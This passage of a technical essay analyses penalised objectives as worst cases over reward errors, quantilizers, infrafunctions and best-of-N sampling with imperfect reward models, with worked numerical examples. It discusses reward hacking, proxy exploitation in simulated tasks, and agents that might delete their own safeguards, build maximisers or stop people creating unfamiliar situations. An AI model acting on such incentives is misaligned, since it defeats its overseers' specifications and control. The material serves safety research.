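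We can turn this price into a fixed set of errors. Adding a constant to g raises both E_μ[g] and Ω*(g) by that constant, because the candidate's probabilities add up to 1. The opponent can therefore subtract Ω*(g) from g, which brings the price to zero and leaves its net gain unchanged. This gives

Ω(μ) = max of E_μ[g] over all g with Ω*(g) ≤ 0,

so the penalised score is the worst case over all true utilities U − g with g in this set. Even the squared penalty is a worst case of this kind. Its set isn't a ball, since it contains errors of any size as long as the opponent makes up for them elsewhere. Against a density ratio h, the opponent uses g = 2λh − λ‖h‖_2², which lowers the utility of the most favoured options and may raise that of the others.

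### Relative entropy and softmax

The KL penalty gives the score E_μ[U] − (1/β)·KL(μ‖ν), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Let Z = E_ν[exp(βU)], and let μ* be the distribution with density ratio exp(βU)/Z. Substituting these into the definition of the KL divergence gives

E_μ[U] − (1/β)·KL(μ‖ν) = (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(μ‖μ*).

Only the last term depends on μ, and it vanishes when μ = μ*. The best candidate is therefore μ*, which multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the utility, a rule known as softmax. Its score is (1/β)·log Z.

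Replacing U with an error g in the same identity gives Ω*(g) = (1/β)·log E_ν[exp(βg)]. This is at most zero when the average of exp(βg) under the reference distribution ν is at most 1, which is the usual limit on the KL opponent. The worst error within this limit is g = (1/β)·log h.

For the trading desk with β = 1, the softmax shares are 38% for plan A, 35% for B and 28% for C, and the score is 5.68. The opponent moves every plan to that value by raising A by 0.68 and lowering B by 0.32 and C by 3.32.

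Softmax gives positive probability to every option that has positive reference probability, and the KL penalty discourages rare options only weakly. If an option has reference probability s, the KL opponent can lower its utility by at most log(1/s)/β. With β = 1, this limit is 4.6 for plan C and 13.8 for an option with a reference probability of one in a million. For the same two options, an L^2 ball of radius 0.5 allows reductions of 5 and 500.

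This leniency matters most when the stated utility has a heavy tail. Suppose the probability of a utility above u falls like 1/u³ under the reference. The average of exp(βU) is then infinite for every β, and no KL penalty is strong enough to stop the agent from raising its score without limit. An agent that samples only options with utility above u gains at least u in stated utility, while its KL divergence grows only like 3·log u. The L^2 norm grows like u^1.5, so the norm penalty grows faster than the gain and a best candidate exists.

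For milder utility functions, the choice of penalty shows up in how the agent responds to the scale of the ratings. The next table goes back to the uniform example, with each constant set so that the best candidate starts with an L^2 norm of 3.54. It gives the norm after a change to the ratings, with the constants held fixed:

| Ratings | Cap, C = 3.54 | Squared penalty, λ = 0.0028 | Norm penalty, ε = 0.02 | KL penalty, 1/β = 0.040 |
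|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 3.54 | 1.99 | 1.64 | 1.22 |
| Unchanged | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 3.54 | 6.30 | 7.63 | 11.20 |

The capped agent departs from the reference by the same amount whatever the stakes. Its value scales with U, a property that Bonalli and colleagues include in their definition of a coherent risk measure. The other agents depart further from the reference as the stakes rise, and the KL agent changes the most. Scale invariance is useful if the ratings have arbitrary units, but it is a drawback if a small spread in the ratings means that there is little to gain, because the capped agent still takes the full risk.

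Even in the middle row, the agents' choices differ. The agents with the cap, the norm penalty and the squared penalty all choose the same distribution, which puts no probability on options below 0.894. The KL agent puts 7% of its probability on those options, and its mean stated utility is 0.960 instead of 0.965.

### What softmax assumes about errors

The online post with the "Lp Ball Theorem" left open what kind of uncertainty about a utility function would lead an agent to use softmax. The answer is the exponential limit, which Brekelmans and colleagues had already worked out. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) reached a related result earlier in an economics paper, *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*. They showed that people who maximise expected utility plus a nonlinear function of their choice probabilities behave as if they were uncertain about their own true utility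 and averse to that uncertainty. Softmax is the case where the added function is an entropy.

Brekelmans and colleagues also brought together several earlier results from machine learning. Ortega and Lee (2014) derived the KL opponent for a single decision. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) analysed entropy bonuses over many steps, and *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* covered convex penalties in general. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) worked in the opposite direction, from a chosen set of rewards to a penalty. For KL, their set limits the error of each action separately, with limits that depend on the policy. It gives the same penalised objective as the exponential limit but contains fewer rewards, so the guarantee is weaker for the same score.

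The analysis extends to the α-divergences, a family that connects KL with the squared penalty. For α other than 0 and 1, the divergence is

(E_ν[h^α] − 1) / (α(α − 1)).

The α-divergence approaches KL as α tends to 1 and equals χ²/2 at α = 2. For α above 1, it is a rescaled power of the L^α norm, so its optimal distributions have the same shape, including the threshold, as those of the norm penalty with q = α. In one example with α = 3 and a weak penalty, an agent choosing between actions worth 1.1 and 0.8 always takes the better one. The opponent still changes the rewards, but it no longer makes the two actions equally good.

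Brekelmans and colleagues used a grid world to show how the opponent acts over many steps. They trained agents with three strengths of entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards choosing all four directions equally often, and then computed the opponent's worst change to the reward of every move. With a strong penalty, the agent spreads its moves and can withstand large changes, but its penalised score is lower. With a weak penalty, it walks almost straight to the goal and can withstand only small ones. In every square, the altered values of the four moves were equal, which confirms that the policies were optimal. The demonstration illustrates the theorem, but it isn't evidence about whether reward errors in practice look like the ones the opponent picks.

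Brekelmans and colleagues also corrected some earlier readings of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds (1/β) times the policy's entropy to its reward. For n actions, this bonus equals (1/β)·log n minus the KL penalty towards the uniform policy. The constant doesn't affect the best policy, but it does affect the opponent. With the raw entropy bonus, the worst error is (1/β)·log π, where π is the probability of the action. This is never positive, so the opponent never lowers rewards, and the policy appears to be robust only to increases in reward.

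The set of permitted errors has the same defect. Eysenbach and Levine required the sum of exp(βg) over the actions to be at most 1. With n actions, an error of zero gives a sum of n, so the set excludes the agent's own stated reward. The set also shrinks as the bonus grows, which led them to conclude that more entropy regularisation can make a policy less robust. Dividing the sum by n, which amounts to using the uniform policy as the reference, puts the stated reward back in the set and makes the set grow as the penalty gets stronger.

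The constant also distorts values. For the actions worth 1.1 and 0.8 with β = 1, the entropy version gives the state a value of 1.65, more than either action is worth. The KL version gives 0.96, which is between the average value of choosing at random, 0.95, and the value of the better action, 1.1.

### Newer results on penalties and wrong rewards

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the opponent's budget ε from the temperature, which is the weight of the entropy bonus. For entropy bonuses, the worst-case return is the ordinary return plus the normalised bonus minus ε. Since ε lowers every policy's score equally, it doesn't affect which policy is best, and the temperature alone determines how cautious the agent is. Under the norm penalty, ε multiplies the norm, so it sets both the opponent's budget and the agent's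 caution.

Ashlag and colleagues also compare which errors different bonuses guard against. A bonus for varied actions guards against an opponent who reacts to the agent's choice within each state. A bonus for visiting varied states guards against an opponent who knows which states the agent visits most and lowers the reward there. At a temperature near zero, the second opponent can lower the reward in any state by at most ε, as with p = ∞. At very high temperatures, only the average reduction over states is limited, which they liken to an L^1 constraint. The comparison is loose because this opponent can lower the reward of one state without limit by raising others, so only a policy that visits all states equally has a finite worst case. An L^1 ball limits increases as well as reductions.

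In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) consider opponents with a budget for general convex penalties. They prove that the penalised return minus a constant is a lower bound on the worst case, and that this bound is exact for entropy and KL. For other penalties there can be a gap. With the squared penalty, for example, the score minus ε²/(4λ) lies below the norm score except where the two touch. In a single decision, the bound is exact for any convex penalty if the conjugate ranges over probability distributions alone, because the opponent can then use its whole budget to lower every reward equally.

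Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned that many rewards in the opponent's set are duplicates. Adding a suitable "shaping" term to a reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. An opponent that searches for the worst reward in small steps can waste steps moving among these duplicates, so Liu and colleagues keep one representative of each group. This leaves the worst case unchanged only if the removed terms add nothing to any policy's return, which they assume by convention. A term that lowered all returns equally would preserve the ranking under a single reward but change the worst-case score.

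In eight simulated tasks, including walking robots and two Atari games, the method raised the average return by between 9% and 108%. The agents it was compared with used the same entropy or KL penalties, so the gains are not evidence that the penalties themselves help. In theory the worst case stays the same, so the gains probably come from easier training. The method also helped when the rewards during training were wrong. For one walking robot, it improved the return under the true reward from −260 to −188, while a random shaping term gave −226 with a wide margin of error.

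*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses KL to limit the opponent in a different way. It starts from a probability distribution over the reward of each answer a language model might give. The opponent shifts this distribution towards low rewards but incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence of the shift. If an answer is equally likely to deserve 0 or 10, and the penalty is 5 per unit of KL, its effective reward is 2.8 instead of the average, 5. Like a separate error limit for each option, this gives the agent no reason to randomise. The paper distinguishes this penalty from the usual KL penalty on the policy, and the two weights can differ.

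*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes earlier work on penalties and robustness as limited to sets that restrict the reward error in each state separately. The paper instead limits correlation, which links the errors in different states, and it presents this link as new. But Gadot and colleagues had already derived a penalty for a set that links the states, the ball with a single radius for all of them, so the paper's new contribution is the use of correlation.

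For errors about how the world responds to actions, however, Ashlag and colleagues prove that no nonzero penalty that depends only on the policy and the assumed transitions between states can equal the resulting loss. For example, if every state gives the same reward, it makes no difference where the agent ends up, so wrong transitions cause no loss, but a penalty that ignores the rewards would still change the score.

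## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of ordinary behaviour

With p = 1, the norm penalty is ε times the largest density ratio, and the best distribution samples evenly from everything above the threshold. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed sampling this way in 2015 as an alternative to maximising expected utility. She called an agent that does so a quantilizer.

A quantilizer with fraction k ranks the options by stated utility and takes them from the top until their combined reference probability reaches k. If the last option would push the total past k, the quantilizer counts only the part of that option's probability that fits. It then samples from these options in proportion to the probability counted. On the trading desk, a quantilizer with k = 0.05 takes all of plan C's 1% and another 4% from plan B's 25%, so it uses C on 20% of days and B on 80%. With k = 1 it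 copies the traders, and with k = 0.01 or less it always picks C.

MIRI presents the idea as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer might meet its threshold in a bizarre way, such as by building a maximiser. A quantilizer seldom does anything very rare under ν unless k is very small.

### Two theorems from one bound

Let c(x) be the hidden cost of option x, the harm that the stated utility leaves out. It is never negative, and the agent knows nothing else about it. A quantilizer's density ratio h is 1/k in the top fraction, 0 below it, and somewhere in between at the boundary. Its expected hidden cost is therefore

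E_μ[c] = E_ν[h c] ≤ (1/k) · E_ν[c].

Taylor's guarantee means that an agent that samples from the top tenth incurs at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the reference, whichever options carry the cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap in which one is rotten. The pick is very likely safe, even for someone who can't tell which apple is rotten.

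Taylor's second theorem shows that the quantilizer has the highest expected stated utility of all distributions that keep the expected hidden cost within 1/k times the reference's for every possible cost function. If some option had a density ratio h above 1/k, a cost function that put all the hidden cost on that option would break this limit, so the condition amounts to h ≤ 1/k everywhere. The agent therefore has a total probability of 1 to distribute and can give each option at most 1/k times its reference probability. It maximises expected stated utility by filling the best option to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

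A commenter on *Explained simply*, a short online introduction to quantilizers, considers the second theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because many other methods also keep an agent close to a trusted policy. The theorem shows that quantilization is the right method when the designer has a policy with a small expected hidden cost and knows nothing else about where the cost lies.

### A one-in-a-million action

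Suppose that an agent's possible actions have ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 under ν. All the ratings are correct except for one action, which has the top rating of 100 but causes damage of 100,000. People take this action once in a million times, so the expected damage under ν is 0.1. The next table shows how agents with different fractions fare:

| Fraction k | Mean stated utility | Expected damage | True expected utility |
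|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate ν) | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 | 94 |
| 0.045 | 97.8 | 2.2 | 95.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 10 | 89.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 100 | −0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 99.995 | 1,000 | −900 |
| Maximise | 100 | 100,000 | −99,900 |

The best fraction is about 0.045. Below it, the stated utility keeps rising slowly while the true utility collapses, so a designer who watched only the second column would see no reason to stop lowering the fraction. *Embedded Agency* describes this as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

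### Choosing the fraction

The radius ε determines k. For p = 1, the threshold b solves E_ν[(U − b)_+] = ε, and k is the reference probability of a utility above b. In the example, the average error is 0.1, so (100 − b)²/200 = 0.1. This gives b ≈ 95.5 and k ≈ 0.045, the best row of the table. The agent's true utility equals the minimum it can guarantee, because the dangerous action is in the top fraction, where the density ratio is largest and an error does the most harm.

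A larger ε lowers the threshold and lets in more options. Once b has fallen to the lowest rating, every option is in use and the density ratio is 1 throughout. At that point E_ν[(U − b)_+] equals E_ν[U] − min U. The agent should therefore imitate ν outright whenever

ε ≥ E_ν[U] − min U.

In the example this happens at ε = 50. One terrible rating can push the limit very high. If people also took an action rated −10 million one time in a million, the limit would be about 10 million. But at ε = 60 the agent would already do almost exactly what people do, leaving out only that action. Taylor also considered an agent that can choose to do nothing, which has a utility of zero. This agent should act only if b is positive, since b is what it can guarantee.

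*Embedded Agency* asks how a designer could estimate the expected error and where a trustworthy ν would come from. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes measuring the error the way a classifier's error is measured, on labelled examples not used in training. If the examples are drawn from ν, standard statistical methods give an upper bound on the expected error that holds with high probability.

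Rare, large errors make the average error hard to estimate. Suppose the designer tests 10,000 actions drawn from ν. There is a 99% chance that the sample misses the dangerous action, in which case the measured error is zero. If the designer knows only that no action is overrated by more than 100,000, they can then conclude with 95% confidence only that the average error is at most 30, because the test could have missed faulty actions that people take 3 times in 10,000. A radius of 30 gives k ≈ 0.77 and a guaranteed utility of 22.5, only slightly more than the 20 that imitation guarantees. Gillen's utilities all lie between 0 and 1, which rules out damage that is large compared with the ordinary range of ratings.

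### Why the very top stays in

The dangerous action has the highest rating of all, so leaving out the very top as well would exclude it. Altair (2023), in *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asked why a quantilizer doesn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th.

In the example, sampling between those percentiles would avoid the damage and give a true utility of 94.5, slightly better than the 94 from the whole top tenth. But this works only because the error is at the top. The L^1 ball also contains errors just below the 99th percentile, or anywhere else. Against the worst of them, the trimmed range guarantees 93.4 and the full top tenth guarantees 94, because the trimmed range has a lower mean rating (94.5 instead of 95) and a higher density ratio (11.1 instead of 10). Taking the single action at the 99th percentile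 guarantees nothing, since the opponent can put the whole error there.

A designer who knows more about the errors can use a different perturbation class. Gillen assumes that the agent has learned a probability distribution over each policy's utility, and that this distribution gives the true utility a high enough density on average under ν. In his toy examples, the best strategy is often close to a quantilizer, but it excludes the policies with the highest estimated utility where those estimates are too noisy.

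*AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, shows that an agent with correct beliefs about the errors in its ratings should maximise expected true utility given those ratings, so it has no reason to sample. In one of the report's examples, true utilities lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and each action's rating has a normally distributed error whose spread varies from action to action. A very high rating nearly always belongs to an action with a large spread, so it is almost no evidence that the action is good. The best choice is an action with a rating fairly close to zero, and the agent can take it every time. But if the agent is wrong about how the errors are distributed, maximising brings back the original problem.

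### Hidden gains as well as hidden costs

Taylor's theorems assume that the hidden part of utility is never positive. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. The true utility is V = U + I, where I is the hidden part, and the agent knows that I averages at least −L under ν, the distribution of human demonstrations. In other words, people may leave something out of their instructions as long as their own behaviour mostly respects it.

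First suppose that I can't exceed some limit c. Then c − I is never negative, so it acts as a hidden cost, and its reference average is at most c + L. The 1/k bound applies to it and gives

E_μ[I] ≥ −L/k − c(1 − k)/k.

Carey proves that no strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer.

Now suppose that I can't fall below −c but can be arbitrarily high. The opponent sets it to −c almost everywhere. To keep the average under ν above −L, it must make I very high somewhere, and it does so on the options that the agent uses least compared with ν. The guarantee therefore depends on the smallest density ratio, λ. Such an agent in effect copies ν with probability λ and can at best optimise with the rest, so its guarantee is at most

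λ(E_ν[U] − L) + (1 − λ)(max U − c).

This is highest at λ = 1 or λ = 0, so the agent should either imitate outright or optimise outright. (As printed, Carey's theorem limits every strategy to the smaller of the two bracketed amounts. The proof supports only the larger, which is enough for the conclusion.)

If I is unbounded above and below, only imitating ν has a guarantee. Against any other strategy, the opponent can lower I on the options the agent chooses more often than ν does and raise it on those the agent chooses less often. The opponent can make these changes arbitrarily large while keeping the average of I under ν the same.

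For ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 and L = 1, the guarantees are as follows:

| Limit on hidden utility | Imitate | Quantilize, k = 0.1 | Optimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 49 | 85 | none |
| At most 10 | 49 | −5 | none |
| At least −30 | 49 | 65 | 70 |
| At least −80 | 49 | 15 | 20 |
| No limit | 49 | none | none |

The second row shows that these results are sensitive to the assumption. Allowing hidden gains of just 10 removes the guarantee for k = 0.1, raises the best fraction from 0.14 to 0.47, and lowers the best guarantee from 86 to 63.

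This happens because Carey limits only the net average of I, so large gains in one place can offset large losses in another. This can't happen with the L^1 ball, because only overrating affects its scores. A designer who wants to quantilize therefore needs evidence that losses are small on average under ν, without counting gains that might offset them.

Such evidence may not exist. MIRI lists a known weakness of quantilizers that arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If half of all ordinary actions have a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden loss of 1,000, people break even on average, but the average overrating of their actions is 500. A quantilizer may happen to favour the losing half and incur the losses without the gains.

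Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with proxy rewards that an agent can exploit. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills must reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot should travel forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward.

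Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and scored badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better than these agents. The quantilizer with k = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory would have predicted success in Video Pinball, the only task in which the hidden reward has an upper limit. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the 1/k bound applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a few games may be far from exact. Video Pinball had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% contained only about four games.

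### Sequences of decisions

These tasks take many steps, and Carey's theorems cover them only if each option is a complete policy. An agent that quantilizes every step separately can stray much further from ν. Suppose it has to name two numbers between 0 and 1, its stated utility is their sum, and ν is uniform. With k = 1/8, quantilizing over pairs gives a random pair with a sum of at least 1.5, and the mean sum is 1.67. Quantilizing each number separately gives two numbers above 0.875, with a mean sum of 1.875. Such pairs are 64 times as likely as under ν, so a hidden harm that occurs only with them is 64 times as large in expectation, whereas quantilizing over pairs would make it at most 8 times as large. As an answer to Altair's question notes, a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is not a policy at the 99th percentile.

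Quantilizing each step separately is safe if hidden costs add up over the steps, because the cost of each step is then at most 1/k times the reference's. Taylor gave an example where they don't add up. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute. The two are equally likely under ν, so quantilizing a single decision can at most double the probability of either. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the resulting file. A million individually harmless trades could then encode a dangerous program.

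Gillen's solution is to quantilize over whole plans but draw the actions one at a time, each conditional on those before it. This gives the same distribution as drawing a complete plan and needs no assumption about how costs combine.

Vanessa Kosoy took the other route in 2018 and worked out what follows if costs do add up, for finite Markov decision processes. The hidden cost is a penalty on each state, and the total is the discounted sum over time. Write d for the agent's occupancy measure over states and d_ν for the reference policy's. The agent then maximises

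expected reward − ε · (largest value of d/d_ν),

which is the norm penalty with q = ∞. The result is usually not a top fraction of anything, because no policy can produce every distribution over states. But the best policy never needs to remember how it reached a state. With ordinary geometric discounting it doesn't need to keep track of time either, although it may have to randomise. Kosoy also showed that a computer can find it in polynomial time by linear programming, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than optimising.

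Normally, a single policy in a Markov decision process is best from every starting state. Here the best behaviour in one state can depend on where the agent might have started, because the worst penalty the opponent can impose also depends on that. Suppose that from state F the reference policy moves to a high-reward state G only 1% of the time, while the agent always does. If the agent always starts in F, it is 100 times as likely to reach G as the reference is. Now suppose that half the time it starts in a different state, from which both the agent and the reference move to G half the time. The reference then reaches G 25.5% of the time overall and the agent 75%, a ratio of only 2.9. The agent behaves the same way in F in both cases, but the penalty is about 34 times smaller in the second.

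### Bits of choice

A 2021 post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page equates a quantilizer with an optimiser whose output is bounded. MIRI had long considered restricting an AI system's output as a means of control and had found it unsatisfactory, so by this argument quantilizers fail too.

In a long list of strategies drawn at random from ν, about one in every 1/k belongs to the top fraction k, so the first such strategy usually appears within a few multiples of 1/k places. Giving its position takes about log₂(1/k) bits, so an optimiser that can output slightly more bits than this can do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if every strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of at least about 2^(−n) under ν, then a quantilizer with k of about 2^(−n) does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.

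The converse holds if ν is something like a random computer program. It fails if ν is based on human behaviour, because a strategy can be easy to describe even though hardly anyone would carry it out. The first half holds for stated utility but not for safety. An optimiser that always searches the same list ends up with a single strategy, and an opponent can put the whole error on that strategy. If the list is drawn afresh from ν each time, picking the best of N strategies makes no strategy more than N times as likely as it is under ν, so this agent has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with k = 1/N.

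The objection is right that a limit on bits alone provides little safety. Each extra bit doubles the bound on the hidden cost, so ten bits multiply it by about a thousand and forty by about a trillion. The usefulness of the bound depends on how much the agent can achieve with a few bits, which depends on ν. If ν is the behaviour of people steering a robot by joystick, and they make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with k = 0.25 always succeeds with only two bits of choice. If ν consists of random motor signals, almost none of which make coffee, the same task needs a tiny k, and the bound is too large to be useful.

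In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor penalises the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so each extra bit adds the same amount to the penalty, whereas each extra bit doubles the norm penalty. The best distribution is still a quantilizer, as it is for any penalty that rises with the largest ratio. Taylor also describes a less obvious way for ν to fail. Suppose that an agent can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do, and that it learns ν by imitating people. Its imitation will nearly always get the puzzle wrong, so ν gives the correct solution very little probability, and a quantilizer based on ν will probably fail as well unless the penalty is very weak.

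The same problem affects the tasks people would most want a powerful agent for. An answer to Altair's question notes that curing cancer is outside the normal range of human behaviour, and that an agent can't do something unlikely while restricting itself to likely things.

How hard it would be to build a quantilizer also depends on k. A newsletter article from the research organisation Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem, while commenters on *Explained simply* think it should be easy to build one by drawing many answers from a language model and choosing at random among the best. Sampling works for a fraction of one in a hundred, but for one in a billion the agent would need a cleverer way to search for good options, and it is not obvious that such a search would sample them in the proportions that ν requires.

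### Would the agent keep sampling?

An agent that can change its own program may not stay a quantilizer. If it judged its future self by U alone, it would expect to gain by removing the random sampling, because a random mix of actions never has higher expected U than the best action in the mix. *Embedded Agency* says that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing actions when it improves itself or builds new agents.

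MIRI answers that handing decisions over to a maximiser is itself an action, and an unusual one under ν. If people would do so once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with k = 0.01 would do so at most once in 1,000, which limits the risk but doesn't remove it. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximiser and suggests also penalising policies that gain much more power than expected. The Forethought piece instead favours a utility function with diminishing returns. An agent with such a function avoids gambles but still maximises expected utility, so it has no random step to delete.

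Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, proposed another solution in the post that contains the Lp Ball Theorem. If the agent's goal is itself to maximise a worst-case score, randomising can be the best way to pursue it, and a more intelligent agent has no reason to stop randomising. Appel calls goals of this kind infrafunctions. An infrafunction F gives a score to every distribution over options, and it must be concave and satisfy a mild continuity condition. Concavity means that a mixture of two distributions scores at least the average of their scores, weighted as in the mixture. Expected utility is the special case where the mixture's score always equals that average.

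Like a convex penalty, an infrafunction can also be described as a worst case. It is a set of utility functions, and the score F(μ) is the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives μ. The score is concave because a mixture is evaluated with a single function, so its score is at least the weighted average of the scores its parts would get separately. Conversely, a score F corresponds to the set of all V with E_μ[V] ≥ F(μ) for every μ. If this set contains a function, it also contains every function that is at least as high everywhere. For the norm penalty, this set is the class that limits only overrating.

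### Keeping the goal after new information

An agent that prefers mixtures can still act inconsistently over time. Suppose it has to order a drink for a guest who likes either tea or coffee, and the set contains both possibilities. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so either drink alone guarantees 0, while choosing by a fair coin guarantees 0.5 in expectation. The agent decides on tea for heads and coffee for tails, and the coin lands heads. If it now applied the worst case afresh, tea would guarantee 0, so it would want to toss again. But an agent that tosses again after heads and orders coffee after tails orders tea only a quarter of the time, so before the first toss this policy guarantees only 0.25.

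Appel's update rule prevents this. After a history h, the agent replaces each utility function V in its set with

P(h) · V(what follows h) + (the part of V's expected value that comes from all other histories).

Here P(h) is the probability of reaching h, and the last term depends on what the agent would do in those other histories. The agent would have ordered coffee after tails, so after heads the function for a tea drinker becomes half the utility of the drink plus 0, and the function for a coffee drinker becomes half the utility of the drink plus 0.5. Ordering tea now gives 0.5 under both functions, and no other choice guarantees as much.

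The dynamic consistency theorem shows that this works in general. After any history h, an agent that maximises the updated infrafunction does at least as well by its original goal as one that switches to any other goal, including an ordinary utility function. This is because the updated score of a plan for what follows h equals the original score of the complete policy that combines that plan with the agent's behaviour in all other histories, so the same plan maximises both scores.

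A drawback is that, to choose an action, the agent has to know what it would have done in situations that never arose. If it would have ordered tea after tails, it should order coffee after heads. The same is true of a quantilizer over complete histories. Suppose its policy for situations that didn't arise already makes some history 10 times as likely as under ν. Since the penalty depends only on the largest ratio, the agent can go up to a ratio of 10 here without increasing it. If it imitates ν everywhere else, any ratio above 1 here adds to the penalty.

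### What commenters objected to

Appel's post assumes a small average error, and one commenter argued that most of the difficulty lies in finding a ν for which this holds. With such a ν, an ordinary quantilizer would also be safe from building a disastrous successor. A policy that builds one has a high stated utility but a very low true utility, so the average error can be small only if such policies are extremely rare under ν. A simple distribution over policies doesn't clearly separate those that build optimisers from those that don't, and near the top of the ranking the optimiser-builders may make up most of the probability. It is also hard to learn whether a policy is safe enough to serve as ν, because testing it many times means running its most dangerous behaviour too.

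This seems right, because the dynamic consistency theorem shows that an agent will keep whatever goal it has, so it will protect a badly chosen radius or reference as firmly as a good one. The commenter did see an advantage in infrafunctions, which can directly represent distrust of unfamiliar situations, but noted that an agent scoring outcomes this way has a reason to stop people from creating such situations.

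Another commenter thought it odd that mild optimisation should need randomness, and suspected that planning for the worst case was the wrong starting point. The true utility function does not react to what the agent chooses, but the worst case stands in for a different danger, which is that a search for high ratings tends to find errors in them. Random sampling weakens the connection between the agent's choice and those errors.

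An agent that stopped maximising the worst case might still randomise. Appel shows that the geometric mean of several non-negative utility functions is also an infrafunction, and an agent can use it as a compromise between them. For the guest, if p is the probability of ordering tea, the geometric mean of the two expected utilities is √(p(1 − p)). This is highest at p = 1/2, so the agent would toss a fair coin.

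## Language models tuned and sampled with an imperfect reward model

Language model developers often use a base model, which writes answers, and a reward model, which scores them. They fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of the base model's answers, then use its scores either to train the base model further or to pick one of several answers it has written. For a given prompt, the base model's distribution over answers, π_ref, is the reference distribution. The predicted reward r̂ is the stated utility, and the true reward r*, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, is the true utility.

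Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the quality of a reward model by its mean squared error on the base model's own answers:

ε² = E_π_ref[(r̂ − r*)²].

This makes ε the L^2 norm of the error under the reference distribution. The true reward therefore lies in the ball of radius ε around the predicted one, and any policy π satisfies

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − ε‖dπ/dπ_ref‖_2.

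Here a developer can try to measure the radius by drawing fresh answers from the base model and checking them. But the inequality depends on the error for one particular prompt, while a test set gives an average over many prompts. A test of a few thousand answers can also miss rare, large errors, as it could for quantilizers.

### Coverage

The squared norm of the density ratio h = dπ/dπ_ref equals the average of h over the answers that π gives. Researchers call it the coverage coefficient, C, and it equals 1 + χ². (Huang and colleagues define χ² divergence with a factor of ½, so they write 1 + 2χ².) If the base model's answers fall in some set a fraction s of the time, and a policy gives only answers from that set, in the same relative proportions as the base model, then C = 1/s. A large coefficient therefore means that the base model covers the policy's answers badly.

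The penalty is ε√C. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that ε is 0.1, which seems small. A policy that always gives an answer the base model gives half the time can lose up to 0.14 to errors in the reward model. If the base model gives that answer only once in a hundred times, the policy can lose up to 1, the whole range. The reward model can be completely wrong about any set of answers with a total probability of 1% and still have an ε of 0.1, so a developer can't use ε to judge its accuracy on any single answer that rare.

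Huang and colleagues show that no method can avoid this if it only samples from the base model and looks up each answer's predicted reward and probability. For any such method and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, they construct a case in which some policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C outperforms the method by at least ε√C/4.

### Five answers, one of them overrated

Suppose that a base model has five possible answers to a prompt, and that the reward model is right about all of them except E:

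| Answer | Base probability | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081, so ε is 0.09. The next table compares several ways of using the predicted rewards:

| Method | Share of E | Mean predicted reward | Mean true reward |
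|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the base model | 1% | 0.447 | 0.438 |
| Best of 4 | 4% | 0.632 | 0.597 |
| Best of 12 | 11% | 0.755 | 0.653 |
| Best of 64 | 47% | 0.891 | 0.464 |
| Best of 256 | 92% | 0.985 | 0.153 |
| KL penalty, best possible weight | 13% | 0.664 | 0.545 |
| L^2 norm penalty, ε = 0.09 | 12% | 0.763 | 0.655 |

Yu and colleagues tested best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scored of N answers. Its true reward peaks at N = 12 and then collapses, while the predicted reward keeps rising. With a KL penalty, no weight gives a true reward above 0.545. Any weight weak enough to move much probability from A to C also multiplies the probability of E many times. The norm penalty has a threshold of 0.547, which rules out A and B and guarantees a true reward of 0.547.

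### Why best-of-N gets worse

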